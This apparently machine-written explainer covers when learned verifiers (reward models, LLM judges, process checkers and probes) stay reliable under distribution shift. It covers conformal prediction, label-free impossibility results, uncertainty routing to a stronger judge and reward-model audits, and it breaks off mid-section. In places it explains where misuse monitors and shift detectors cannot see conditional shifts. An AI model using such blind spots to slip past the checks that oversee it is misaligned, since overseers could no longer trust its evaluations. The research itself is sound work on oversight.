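# Knowing when a learned verifier can be trusted under distribution shift

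## What a learned verifier is, and why its reliability does not carry over by itself

A learned verifier is a trained model that judges another system's output or behaviour. Developers of language models use verifiers to score answers during training, pick the best of several drafts, grade one model against another and watch for misuse. A fixed rule can check some outputs, as a unit test does for code or an answer key does for sums. Most tasks have no such rule, and people are too slow and expensive to check every output, so a model does the checking. Developers measure how often the verifier is right on examples whose correct verdicts are known, then run it on other data, where that measurement may no longer hold.

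One kind of learned verifier, the *reward model*, learns from human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request, such as two drafts of an email declining an invitation, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual training objective, which depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would leave it unchanged. They therefore advise reading the scores mainly as a ranking unless someone has checked what the numbers mean.

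An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to assess or compare answers. A shop with a customer-service chatbot might have a second language model score each reply about a late parcel for accuracy, from 0 to 1. A *reasoning checker* examines a worked solution, as when a tutoring app marks the first wrong line of algebra. Checkers that score the whole solution are called outcome reward models, and those that score every step are called process reward models. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output. The provider of an email assistant could use one to flag requests for a phishing message.

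All of these can lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues survey, a reward model was right in 72.3% of familiar comparisons. The figure fell to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. A process reward model trained on mathematics did adequately in physics and chemistry but much worse in psychology and history.

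### Three meanings of "reliable"

Reliability can mean that a verifier ranks cases correctly. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It can also mean that the verifier's scores are calibrated, so that verdicts given 0.8 are right 80% of the time, or that the verifier keeps its operating point, meaning the true-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold in use. When the data change, a verifier can keep one of these properties and lose another.

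A judge might score every answer either 0.8 or 0.2 and accept those above 0.5. On its home data, 500 of 1,000 answers are correct. The judge gives 0.8 to 400 of the correct answers and 100 of the incorrect ones. Its scores are calibrated, since 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, as are 20% of those scored 0.2. The table compares this case with three in which the situation has changed.

| Situation | AUROC | Higher score in use, and share correct at that score | True-positive and false-positive rates at 0.5 |
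|---|---|---|---|
| Home data, half the answers correct | 0.80 | 0.8, of which 80% correct | 80% and 20% |
| Harder questions, a tenth of the answers correct | 0.80 | 0.8, of which 31% correct | 80% and 20% |
| Longer answers, every score halves | 0.80 | 0.4, of which 80% correct | 0% and 0% |
| New subject, every answer gets 0.5, half are correct | 0.50 | 0.5, of which 50% correct | 0% and 0% |

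On the harder questions, the judge scores correct and incorrect answers as it did before, and only their proportions differ. Its ranking and operating point therefore stay the same, but its scores are no longer calibrated, since only 80 of the 260 answers scored 0.8 are correct. The selective error, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, rises from 20% to 69%. When every score is halved, the ranking stays the same but the judge accepts no answers. On the new subject, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

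Real judges show the same separation between good ranking and good probabilities. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked eight small open models to score answers in eight domains, including arithmetic, summarization and code. They prove the fact behind the third row of the table, that any strictly increasing change of scale leaves the AUROC unchanged. A good ranking is therefore no evidence of good probabilities. The AUROC changed by 0.117 on average between domains. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 and averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. The test sets held only 24 items each, so single values are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain the high average.

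A decision threshold that works on one dataset can also work poorly on another. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets held out of training. The best single threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default threshold of 0.5. Correcting the probabilities does not necessarily improve the decisions. When Afrin and Shihab rescaled each judge's scores with a map fitted on the other domains and kept the threshold at 0.5, the acceptance rate (the share of cases the judge decides itself) fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

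The rates at which a verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, while the share of correct answers in the labelled sample varies from 25% to 75%. Because those rates stay fixed, one can correct for the changing share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the effect of measuring the rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. Even moderate differences between the models' true rates distort the estimated accuracy, and distort comparisons between models more.

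### How source and target can differ

The *source* is the distribution used to fit and evaluate the verifier, and the *target* is the distribution it is applied to. X denotes everything the verifier receives, such as a question and an answer, and Y denotes the correct verdict.

Under *covariate shift*, the frequency of inputs changes, but the probability that a given verdict is correct for a given input stays the same. For example, the share of coding questions a judge receives might rise from one in ten to five in ten, while coding answers remain as likely to be right as before. Under *conditional shift*, the probability that a given verdict is correct for the same input changes. Suppose the shop with the chatbot shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, and the judge receives only the customer's question and the reply. A reply that promises a refund after 45 days was correct before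 the change but is now incorrect. Under *label shift*, the share of correct answers changes, but correct and incorrect answers each look the same as before. The harder questions in the table are an example.

Lack of overlap is a separate problem. If the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, the source labels don't determine the correct verdicts for those inputs, and the condition for covariate shift holds vacuously for them. This is common when the source and target are different tasks. Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their word counts, and its median AUROC was 1.0, a perfect separation. They claim this only for word counts, and other representations of the same texts might overlap.

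### Split conformal prediction and the condition behind it

Many methods that provide guarantees about a verifier build on conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of verdicts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the split version in four steps, shown here for a judge that assigns a probability to "correct" and the rest to "incorrect".

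1. Choose a score that measures how badly a verdict fits a case. One minus the verdict's probability will do. If the judge gives 0.85 to "correct", the score is 0.15 for "correct" and 0.85 for "incorrect".
2. Take labelled examples that played no part in building the judge or the score. These form the calibration set. Compute the score of each example at its true verdict.
3. Sort the n scores and pick the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the miss rate one will tolerate. With 99 examples and α = 0.1 this is the 90th. Suppose it equals 0.7.
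4. For a new case, return every verdict whose score is at most 0.7. The case above yields the set {correct}. A case to which the judge gives 0.6 yields both verdicts, since their scores are 0.4 and 0.6.

The set's coverage, the probability that it contains the correct verdict, is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any judge, but a bad judge gets large sets. With two possible verdicts, a set that contains both amounts to abstention.

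The reason is that if nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. This requires *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of all 100 cases stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a calibration set from the source and a new case from the target generally are not, because the new score may tend towards the high ranks.

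The coverage is an average over cases, so a procedure can reach 90% while missing every case of a kind that makes up a tenth of the traffic. Also, exchangeability is sufficient for coverage but not necessary. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the mean of the data that leaves the ranks of new scores perfectly uniform. Coverage still holds after this change, and a running test of exchangeability based on those ranks does not detect it.

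### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Suppose a judge whose accuracy was measured on school mathematics starts receiving questions on contract law. Its verdicts on the law questions could be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, with exactly the same questions, answers and judge's scores in both cases. The two cases differ only in the correct verdicts, which nobody has recorded.

Any method that works without target labels receives the same inputs in both worlds: labelled mathematics, unlabelled law, the judge itself and perhaps some random numbers. Its output therefore has the same distribution in both. If it reports an accuracy of v, its error is |v − 0.9| in one world and |v − 0.5| in the other. These errors add up to at least 0.4, so one of them is at least 20 percentage points. Reporting 70% minimizes the larger error, but is wrong by 20 points in both worlds. With another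 million unlabelled law questions, we would know more about the questions but not about whether the judge's verdicts are correct. The mathematics data contained no law, so no source label contradicts either world, even without a conditional shift.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general statement in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the full source distribution, including labels, and the full distribution of target inputs. We can then determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with our assumptions, leaves only one possible rule for the probability of each verdict given each target input. If we know the rule, we can calculate every classifier's error rate. If two rules remain possible, we can build a classifier that answers "incorrect" wherever "correct" is more probable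 under the first rule than under the second, and answers "correct" wherever it is less probable. This classifier errs more often under the first rule, so the same data are compatible with two error rates. The two rules might give equal accuracy for a particular verifier, but we can't assume that they will.

Every label-free estimate therefore rests on an assumption about the shift, and an estimate that is right under one assumption can be wrong under another. The harder questions in the table show how much the estimates can differ. Without labels, one would see only that the judge now gives a score of 0.8 to 260 answers in 1,000, down from 500. If covariate shift explains the fall, and the score is treated as the whole input, then 80% of answers scored 0.8 are still correct and the selective error is 20%. If label shift explains it, the selective error is 69%.

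In 2026, Afrin and Shihab extended the argument from accuracy to calibration. Suppose all target cases look alike, but a quarter of them are correct in one possible world and three quarters in another. Any repaired score is the same in both worlds, so it is off by at least 1/4 in one of them. (If the shares are zero and one instead, the bound is 1/2.) They also show that knowing the target accuracy would not be enough. Suppose a judge gives scores of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often and is perfectly calibrated on its original distribution. If target answers scored 1/4 are correct three quarters of the time and those scored 3/4 are correct a quarter of the time, overall accuracy is still 1/2, but the calibration error is 1/2.

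*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, neither a more capable judge nor access to the model's internals helps to check a verifier without true labels. Any estimate of calibration error that uses no true labels can miss by at least 1/2, however capable the evaluating model is and however many queries it answers. Access to the model's internals helps only if it narrows the possible errors to a family with few parameters, a condition that matters when the verifier is a probe. The constant 1/2 comes from an extreme case, a verifier that is always certain and always wrong. For a verifier that always reports 0.8, the calibration error lies between 0 and 0.8, so an estimate without labels can miss by 0.4, which is still too much for it to be useful. A second judge does add information if one assumes that it is accurate on the target distribution, but that assumption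 would itself need checking.

Shift detectors have the same limitation. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for models of tabular data that raises an alarm from unlabelled batches. They prove that when a batch has the same input distribution as the source, the monitor raises an alarm with probability at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of calibration rounds. This bound limits false alarms, but it also limits true alarms under a purely conditional shift, because the input distribution stays the same. At α = 0.05 and K = 99, the monitor would raise an alarm at most 6% of the time, even if every verdict had become wrong.

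Prediction sets can escape error by growing, and Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, calculate how much they must grow. Let Γ be the set that a label-free method returns for a case with two possible verdicts, and suppose the method guarantees coverage of 1 − α under every conditional law, that is, whatever the chance of each verdict given each input. Consider a world in which the correct verdict is always "incorrect" and one in which it is always "correct". The unlabelled data are the same, so Γ has the same distribution in both. The guarantee in the first world requires

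P("incorrect" is in Γ) ≥ 1 − α,

and in the second world it requires

P("correct" is in Γ) ≥ 1 − α.

The average number of verdicts in Γ is the sum of these two probabilities, so it is at least 2(1 − α). At 90% coverage, this lower bound is 1.8 out of a possible 2.

The bound cannot be raised, because a trivial rule attains it by returning both verdicts 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. If empty sets are not allowed, a method at 90% coverage must return both verdicts in at least 80% of cases. It can return a single verdict in at most one case in five, and choosing that verdict by coin toss would still meet the guarantee. Results in practice can be close to this. On 336 transfers between natural tasks, a method that Shihab and Afrin designed for changing mixtures of traffic reached 96.2% coverage with sets that averaged 1.87 verdicts.

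Guaranteeing coverage without labels can also make prediction sets less informative about one kind of verdict. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires coverage separately for every class, so a checker cannot meet an average target while missing most of the incorrect solutions. The paper compares one world in which incorrect solutions occur only among familiar-looking inputs with another in which they also occur in a region where the checker's scores make that verdict look unlikely. A label-free rule that provides coverage in both worlds must include "incorrect" in many of its sets throughout that region, even though those inclusions are unnecessary in the first world.

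### Assumptions that restore an answer

These theorems concern guarantees that hold under every possible shift. They do not imply that label-free methods fail on most shifts, and Han and colleagues say explicitly that such methods can work when the shift has useful structure. The user has to supply a reason to exclude one of the two worlds.

The most common reason that source errors can be used to calculate target error is covariate shift with overlap, where each input keeps its chance of a correct verdict and every target input also occurs in the source. Garg and colleagues show that weighting the source errors by how much more frequent each input is in the target then gives the target error exactly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels. Label shift also suffices, with weights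 on the verdicts instead of the inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a system that sorts user requests and should refuse those outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the share of right decisions among those the system accepted fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting brought it back to 93.5%, at an acceptance rate of 45.5%.

One can assume a limit on how much a property changes under shift instead of assuming that it stays exactly the same. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests limiting how far the distribution of confidence scores may move between validation and target data, or using several labelled source domains to get a worst-case bound. Either approach gives a range for the error, but that range is only as credible as the assumed limit.

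Several verifiers together can supply a different kind of evidence if their errors are independent given the true answer. When there are only two possible verdicts, two such judges who are each right 90% of the time agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, while two who are each right half the time agree in 50%. Unlabelled data can therefore distinguish the two worlds of the law questions if we also assume that the judges beat chance, since two judges who are each right 10% of the time also agree in 82% of cases. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses this principle to estimate the reliabilities of a group of language models, and warns that the estimates depend on the assumption of independent errors and may differ from the true values. Language models trained on similar text plausibly share mistakes, which would increase their agreement and make them seem more reliable than they are.

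Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption about the shift is false, as when the source and target texts clearly do not overlap, but they cannot show that one is true. Afrin and Shihab tested a correction built for label shift, which worked on artificial label shift but made the scores worse in 49% of transfers between real tasks.

The remaining option is to label some examples from the target distribution. Afrin and Shihab found that even 16 target labels helped. A two-parameter rescaling of the judge's scores did harm in 34% of transfers when they fitted it on source data and in 12% when they fitted it on those 16 labels. For a simpler one-parameter rescaling, the figures were 13% and 9%, a difference well within the noise. Guarantees require more labels. When configured to cover each of two verdicts 90% of the time with 95% confidence, the audit procedure of Han and colleagues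 cannot exclude a verdict from any set until it has 42 labelled examples of that verdict.

Recalibrating on fresh labels does not undo the damage from a conditional shift. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating after a conditional shift of 5% severity brought the share of right decisions back to 91.3% by roughly halving the acceptance rate. At 10% severity, the recalibrated system accepted nothing.

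## A reward model that asks a stronger judge when it is unsure

A reward model scores an answer in one pass, so it is fast enough to use throughout training. An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is much slower, but often more accurate on unfamiliar material. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine the two. Their reward model compares most pairs of answers, and a strong judge decides the pairs that lie far from the reward model's training data. Developers can calculate this distance without knowing which answer is better. The method works only if the reward model tends to get the distant pairs wrong.

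### How reward models fail on new prompts and answers

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023), from the data company Scale AI, is an early measurement of how distribution shift affects a reward model's accuracy. The researchers tested a small open reward model on human comparisons between summaries, after randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words in the texts. The reward model became less accurate as the garbling increased. Garbled answers lowered accuracy more than garbled prompts, and even entirely random prompts lowered it less than the researchers expected. This robustness to new prompts is not reassuring, because the model's scores apparently depended little on the text being summarized.

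The model's confidence was most misleading on answers close to the training data. When the answers were lightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. When they were heavily garbled, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original answers. However, random word changes are a crude substitute for new tasks, and the experiment tested only one small model.

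Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested more realistic changes on two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small scoring layer to a language model and applies it to the internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward model instead uses the score β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where β is a constant, to measure how much more likely the trained language model π is to write answer y to prompt x than the original model π₀ was. The researchers built both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them on the same comparisons. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly.

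| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

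Both kinds of reward model lost accuracy outside their training distribution, even when they were highly accurate within it. Reward models trained on mathematics ranked 97% of familiar pairs correctly but did little better than chance on chat and code. Explicit models trained on chat lost 9 percentage points of accuracy when only the wording or language of the answers changed, and 13 points on mathematics and code.

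Implicit models can fail badly when responses are reworded. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree, then paraphrased the responses. The explicit models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than chance. Training an implicit model raises the probability of the preferred words, which can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, including synonyms.

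Explicit reward models also struggle with small differences in content. The hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, contains pairs of answers that differ subtly in content and whose style favours the worse answer. Xu and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of 2024, ranked 46.6% of these pairs correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model prompted as a judge, ranked 78.9% correctly without special training for the task.

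### Why the uncertainty belongs to a pair of answers

Training on preferences fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so two equally good reward models can give very different scores. Suppose one model gives scores of 3 and 1 to two drafts of an email declining an invitation, and another gives them 103 and 101. Both models score the first draft 2 points higher than the second, but their scores for the first draft differ by 100. If we measured uncertainty by how much the models' scores for the same draft differ, we would wrongly conclude that the quality of each draft was almost unknown.

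Xu and colleagues therefore argue that uncertainty about a single answer's score is ill defined when the data contain only preferences. Even unlimited preference data would not determine the score. Direct ratings of single answers would, but they are scarcer than comparisons.

The same ambiguity affects a detector that Pikus and colleagues tested. It flags unfamiliar material using −log(eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Adding ten to both scores lowers this quantity by ten but doesn't change the predicted preference. The detector's output therefore depends partly on a shared constant that training leaves arbitrary, though the detector did get better at recognizing garbled text as the garbling increased.

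Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and both answers together and estimates how much better the first answer is. They trained one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons, presenting each pair in both orders so that the model would not favour one position.

The last layer of this model is a Gaussian-process layer, which measures how far a new pair is from the training pairs. The language model first turns the prompt and answers into a vector h. The layer then converts h into a vector φ of 4,096 features, each a cosine of a random combination of the entries of h. A weighted sum of these features gives the raw score difference g. After training, one more pass over the data produces a matrix Σ. Its inverse adds up the products φᵢφᵢᵀ over all training pairs, giving most weight to pairs where the predicted preference is close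 to even, plus a small constant in every direction. Σ is therefore small in directions that the training pairs cover well and large elsewhere. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a scaling constant, set to 10. If the training data contain many pairs with similar features, φᵀΣφ is close to zero and u is close to 1. As the new pair moves away from the training data, u grows. At u = 1.3, for example, φᵀΣφ is about 0.07, and at u = 1.45 it is about 0.11. The model's final output is g/u, so a larger uncertainty moves the predicted preference towards a tie but never reverses it.

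g and u describe different kinds of uncertainty. If g is close to zero, people would probably disagree about which answer is better, as they might about two equally polite emails. More data would not remove this disagreement, and a stronger judge would have no correct verdict to find. If u is large, the model lacked similar training examples, and a judge with broader knowledge may do better. Xu and colleagues therefore use only u to decide which pairs to send to the stronger judge. This assumes that a g near zero reliably indicates a close call, which is doubtful far from the training data. Their experiments compare this rule with sending random pairs, so they don't show whether it works better than sending the pairs with the smallest score differences.

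The system uses the preference model's output unless u exceeds a chosen threshold. Above that threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers and judges the first better, the second better, or the two tied. During policy training, the system converts these verdicts into score differences of 2, −2 and 0, respectively. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the first answer is better.

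Because u does not depend on the correct verdict for the new pair, it can reveal unfamiliar inputs but cannot detect a purely conditional shift, such as the shop's change of refund policy.

### What routing gained

On both benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used, accuracy tended to fall as u rose. The p-values were below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and below 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench (11,943 pairs). They are this small in large part because there are so many pairs, and a rank correlation of only about −0.2 would be enough to produce them. The uncertainty is clearly related to errors, but it may still be a weak guide to whether any particular verdict is wrong.

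Average uncertainty is also a poor guide to which dataset is harder. It was higher on both benchmarks than on the home data, but accuracy was 79.3% on held-out home data, 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. The shift to RewardBench therefore raised average uncertainty but not the error rate. The home data may have contained more close calls.

Within a benchmark, sending the judge the most uncertain pairs worked better than sending it the same number of random pairs. The table shows the share of RM-Bench pairs ranked correctly.

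| Share of pairs sent to the judge | All pairs, uncertain ones sent | All pairs, random ones sent | Hard pairs, uncertain ones sent | Hard pairs, random ones sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

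Most of the improvement came from mathematics and code, where the preference model was weakest. With 44.1% of pairs sent to the judge, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in code. In the safety part of RewardBench, random routing did better than uncertainty-based routing, with 91.6% accuracy against 90.0% when 42.5% of all pairs went to the judge.

The judge takes longer over uncertain pairs, so uncertainty routing takes more time than random routing for the same number of calls. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%. Random routing sent 42.5% of pairs in 541 seconds and reached 89.1%. The advantage of uncertainty routing was therefore 1.5 percentage points at equal time, compared with 2.4 points at an equal number of calls.

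The threshold also does not determine in advance what share of pairs will go to the judge. A threshold of 1.30 sent 44.1% of pairs to the judge on RM-Bench but only 9.0% during language model training. The threshold does not guarantee any particular selective error, because such a guarantee would require labelled examples.

That training experiment tested whether better comparisons lead to a better policy, the language model being trained. For each of 19,456 prompts, the policy wrote four answers, which form six pairs. Training raises or lowers an answer's probability according to its advantage, which here is the average of its score differences from the other three answers. Since the advantage depends only on these differences, a pairwise model is enough to calculate it.

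The effect on the policy was small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the original model won 24.5% of comparisons with an older version of GPT-4. Training with the preference model alone raised this to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge gave 29.8%, and sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. The confidence intervals are about two percentage points either way, too wide to reliably separate the three trained policies. Uncertainty routing also beat random routing at every threshold on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of instruction following, but on MT-Bench random routing did better at one threshold. Other language models graded all three tests, so these results also depend on learned verifiers.

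### Ensembles and Bayesian heads

A distance-aware layer is only one way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four other methods on the same data:

- An ensemble of 20 small scoring networks shares one frozen language model, and the spread of their scores serves as the uncertainty.
- An ensemble of eight adapters also uses the spread of scores, but each adapter changes the language model itself through a small number of extra weights.
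- A dropout method runs an implicit reward model 20 times with random parts of its final representation switched off.
- A Bayesian linear head uses one scoring layer with a probability distribution over its weights. For an answer with representation z, the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H summarizes the training data. This has much the same form as the Gaussian-process layer's φᵀΣφ.

All four score single answers, so they must handle the arbitrary constant in the scores. The two ensembles add a penalty during training that pulls the scores towards zero, a step that *RewardUQ* describes as crucial and often overlooked. The Bayesian head has a related difficulty because its matrix H is built from differences between the representations of two answers to the same prompt. Anything in the representation that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so more comparisons never reduce the uncertainty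 about it.

To evaluate the estimates, *RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval around its score, whose width is proportional to the uncertainty. A verdict counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If w is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and CT and CF are these two rates, the paper's ranking score is

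CT/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly. It is confident about 400 of those and about 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its ranking score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or about 0.37. A second model with the same accuracy is confident about 560 correct verdicts and 108 wrong ones, which also gives about 0.37. If each model decided only the pairs it was confident about, the first would have a selective error of 9% and the second 16%. Anyone choosing a model for routing should therefore check separately how often it is confident when it is right and how often when it is wrong.

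The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a large set of chat comparisons. Methods that freeze the language model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. When the starting model was general-purpose, the adapter and dropout methods did better than methods that freeze it, because they also retrain the language model. Xu and colleagues also started from a general-purpose model, so a different starting model might improve their estimates, although *RewardUQ* did not test their layer.

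Larger models generally ranked answers at least as well as smaller ones, but the gains in ranking score diminished with size. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence. As models grew, their confident correct verdicts increased faster than their confident errors decreased. The ensemble of small networks also produced much less reliable intervals at 32 billion parameters when it started from a general-purpose model. These results all come from RewardBench, and the study did not train any policies with the reward models.

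### When the models agree and are wrong

The main objection to ensembles is that models with the same base and training data can make the same mistake. Suppose longer answers usually won in the training comparisons because they were more complete. Twenty scoring networks could all learn to favour length and then score a long wrong answer above a short correct one. Their scores would be close together, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimate would be low. A distance-aware layer does not depend on disagreement between networks, but it could fail on the same pair because a long, well-written answer would closely resemble the training data.

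*RewardUQ*'s result on starting models is consistent with the objection, though the paper does not measure how often ensemble members make the same mistakes. When the language model is frozen, every member uses the same representation, and the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on how good that representation is.

The routing results give more direct evidence that the preference model can be wrong when its uncertainty is low. On RM-Bench, sending every pair to the judge would raise accuracy by 20.1 percentage points, while sending only the most uncertain 44.1% raised it by 13.9 points. The other 6.2 points would come from the pairs that the preference model kept, so the judge would be more accurate on those pairs by about 11 points. This figure is approximate because the benchmark's average weights its four subjects equally. Many of the preference model's mistakes were therefore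 on pairs that its uncertainty estimate treated as familiar.

A judge from a different model family is less likely to repeat those mistakes. On the chat part of RewardBench, the preference model alone was right 95.8% of the time, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 95.5% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on chat to 98.3%. The combination could beat both models only because they made some of their mistakes on different pairs.

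Reward models from different developers can still share weaknesses. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on chat data altered in ten ways, such as adding typing errors to the prompt or replacing words in the answers with synonyms. For each pair of answers, it measured the probability that the model gave to the one people preferred, before and after the alteration, and then tested whether the average drop was larger than chance would explain. Translating the answers into another language caused a significant drop in 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20. Adding spaces around the punctuation in prompts did so in only three. As in the experiment by Pikus and colleagues, changes to answers generally did more harm than changes to prompts.

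The models in such an ensemble could therefore all become unreliable together on translated answers. But the audit does not show that they would make the same errors, because a model can lose confidence and still rank the answers correctly.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Zang and colleagues also examined whether such losses of confidence affect policies trained with the reward models. They chose ten of the 26 reward models, five with small losses and five with large ones. They used each to train two policies, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses to 100 prompts, judging only their content.

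The change in a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the second policy did. The rank correlation was −0.261 (p = 0.47), and its sign was the opposite of the expected one, since a smaller loss of accuracy went with a slightly worse policy. The loss of confidence, measured as the average drop divided by its standard deviation, had a correlation of −0.881 with the policy's win rate.

One plausible reason is that accuracy ignores the size of a preference. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, which drops to 0.6 after someone rewords both answers. The model still ranks them correctly, so its accuracy does not change, but the difference between their scores falls from 2.2 to 0.4. A training method that uses score differences directly would then receive a much weaker signal.

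Ten reward models are too few to show that accuracy has no predictive value, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant. Choosing models from the two ends of the confidence scale also favours confidence over accuracy as a predictor. The result is still a reason for caution about Xu and colleagues' benchmark gains, because routing raised accuracy on RM-Bench by up to 13.9 percentage points but the policy's win rate by at most 1.7. The confidence measure can't replace u in routing, because calculating it requires knowing which answer people prefer.

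## An LLM judge whose mix of tasks changes

Unlike routing by uncertainty, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, but that guarantee can fail when an LLM judge's mix of tasks changes, even if the judge gets no worse at any kind of question. For example, if the judge makes more mistakes on code than on simple factual questions, its overall error rate rises when its traffic shifts from those questions to code.

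Someone who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that have become more common. In September 2026, Shihab and Afrin tested a version of this correction, called confidence-set weighted conformal prediction (CS-WCP), for users who can only estimate the change. They applied it to eight small open judges and moved each judge between mixes of tasks. Average coverage stayed above the 90% target, but mostly because the method returned both possible verdicts.

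### Reweighting the calibration set

An LLM judge might be calibrated on 100 labelled source cases, 80 easy and 20 hard. The correct verdict in each case has a score, and the prediction set misses that verdict if the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the sets miss the correct verdict in four easy cases (5%) and six hard ones (30%), which is 10% of all source cases. If the target is 40% easy and 60% hard, the same threshold gives a miss rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

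*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore the coverage. The method weights each calibration case by the density ratio w(x), which is how many times more frequent an input x is in the target than in the source. Here the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for easy cases and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for hard ones, so the total weight is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100. The cases above 0.7 have a weight of 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 3 = 20. The weighted miss rate is therefore 20%, the same as in the target, and the threshold must rise. To miss 10%, the cases above the new threshold could be three hard ones and two easy ones, with a combined weight of 10.

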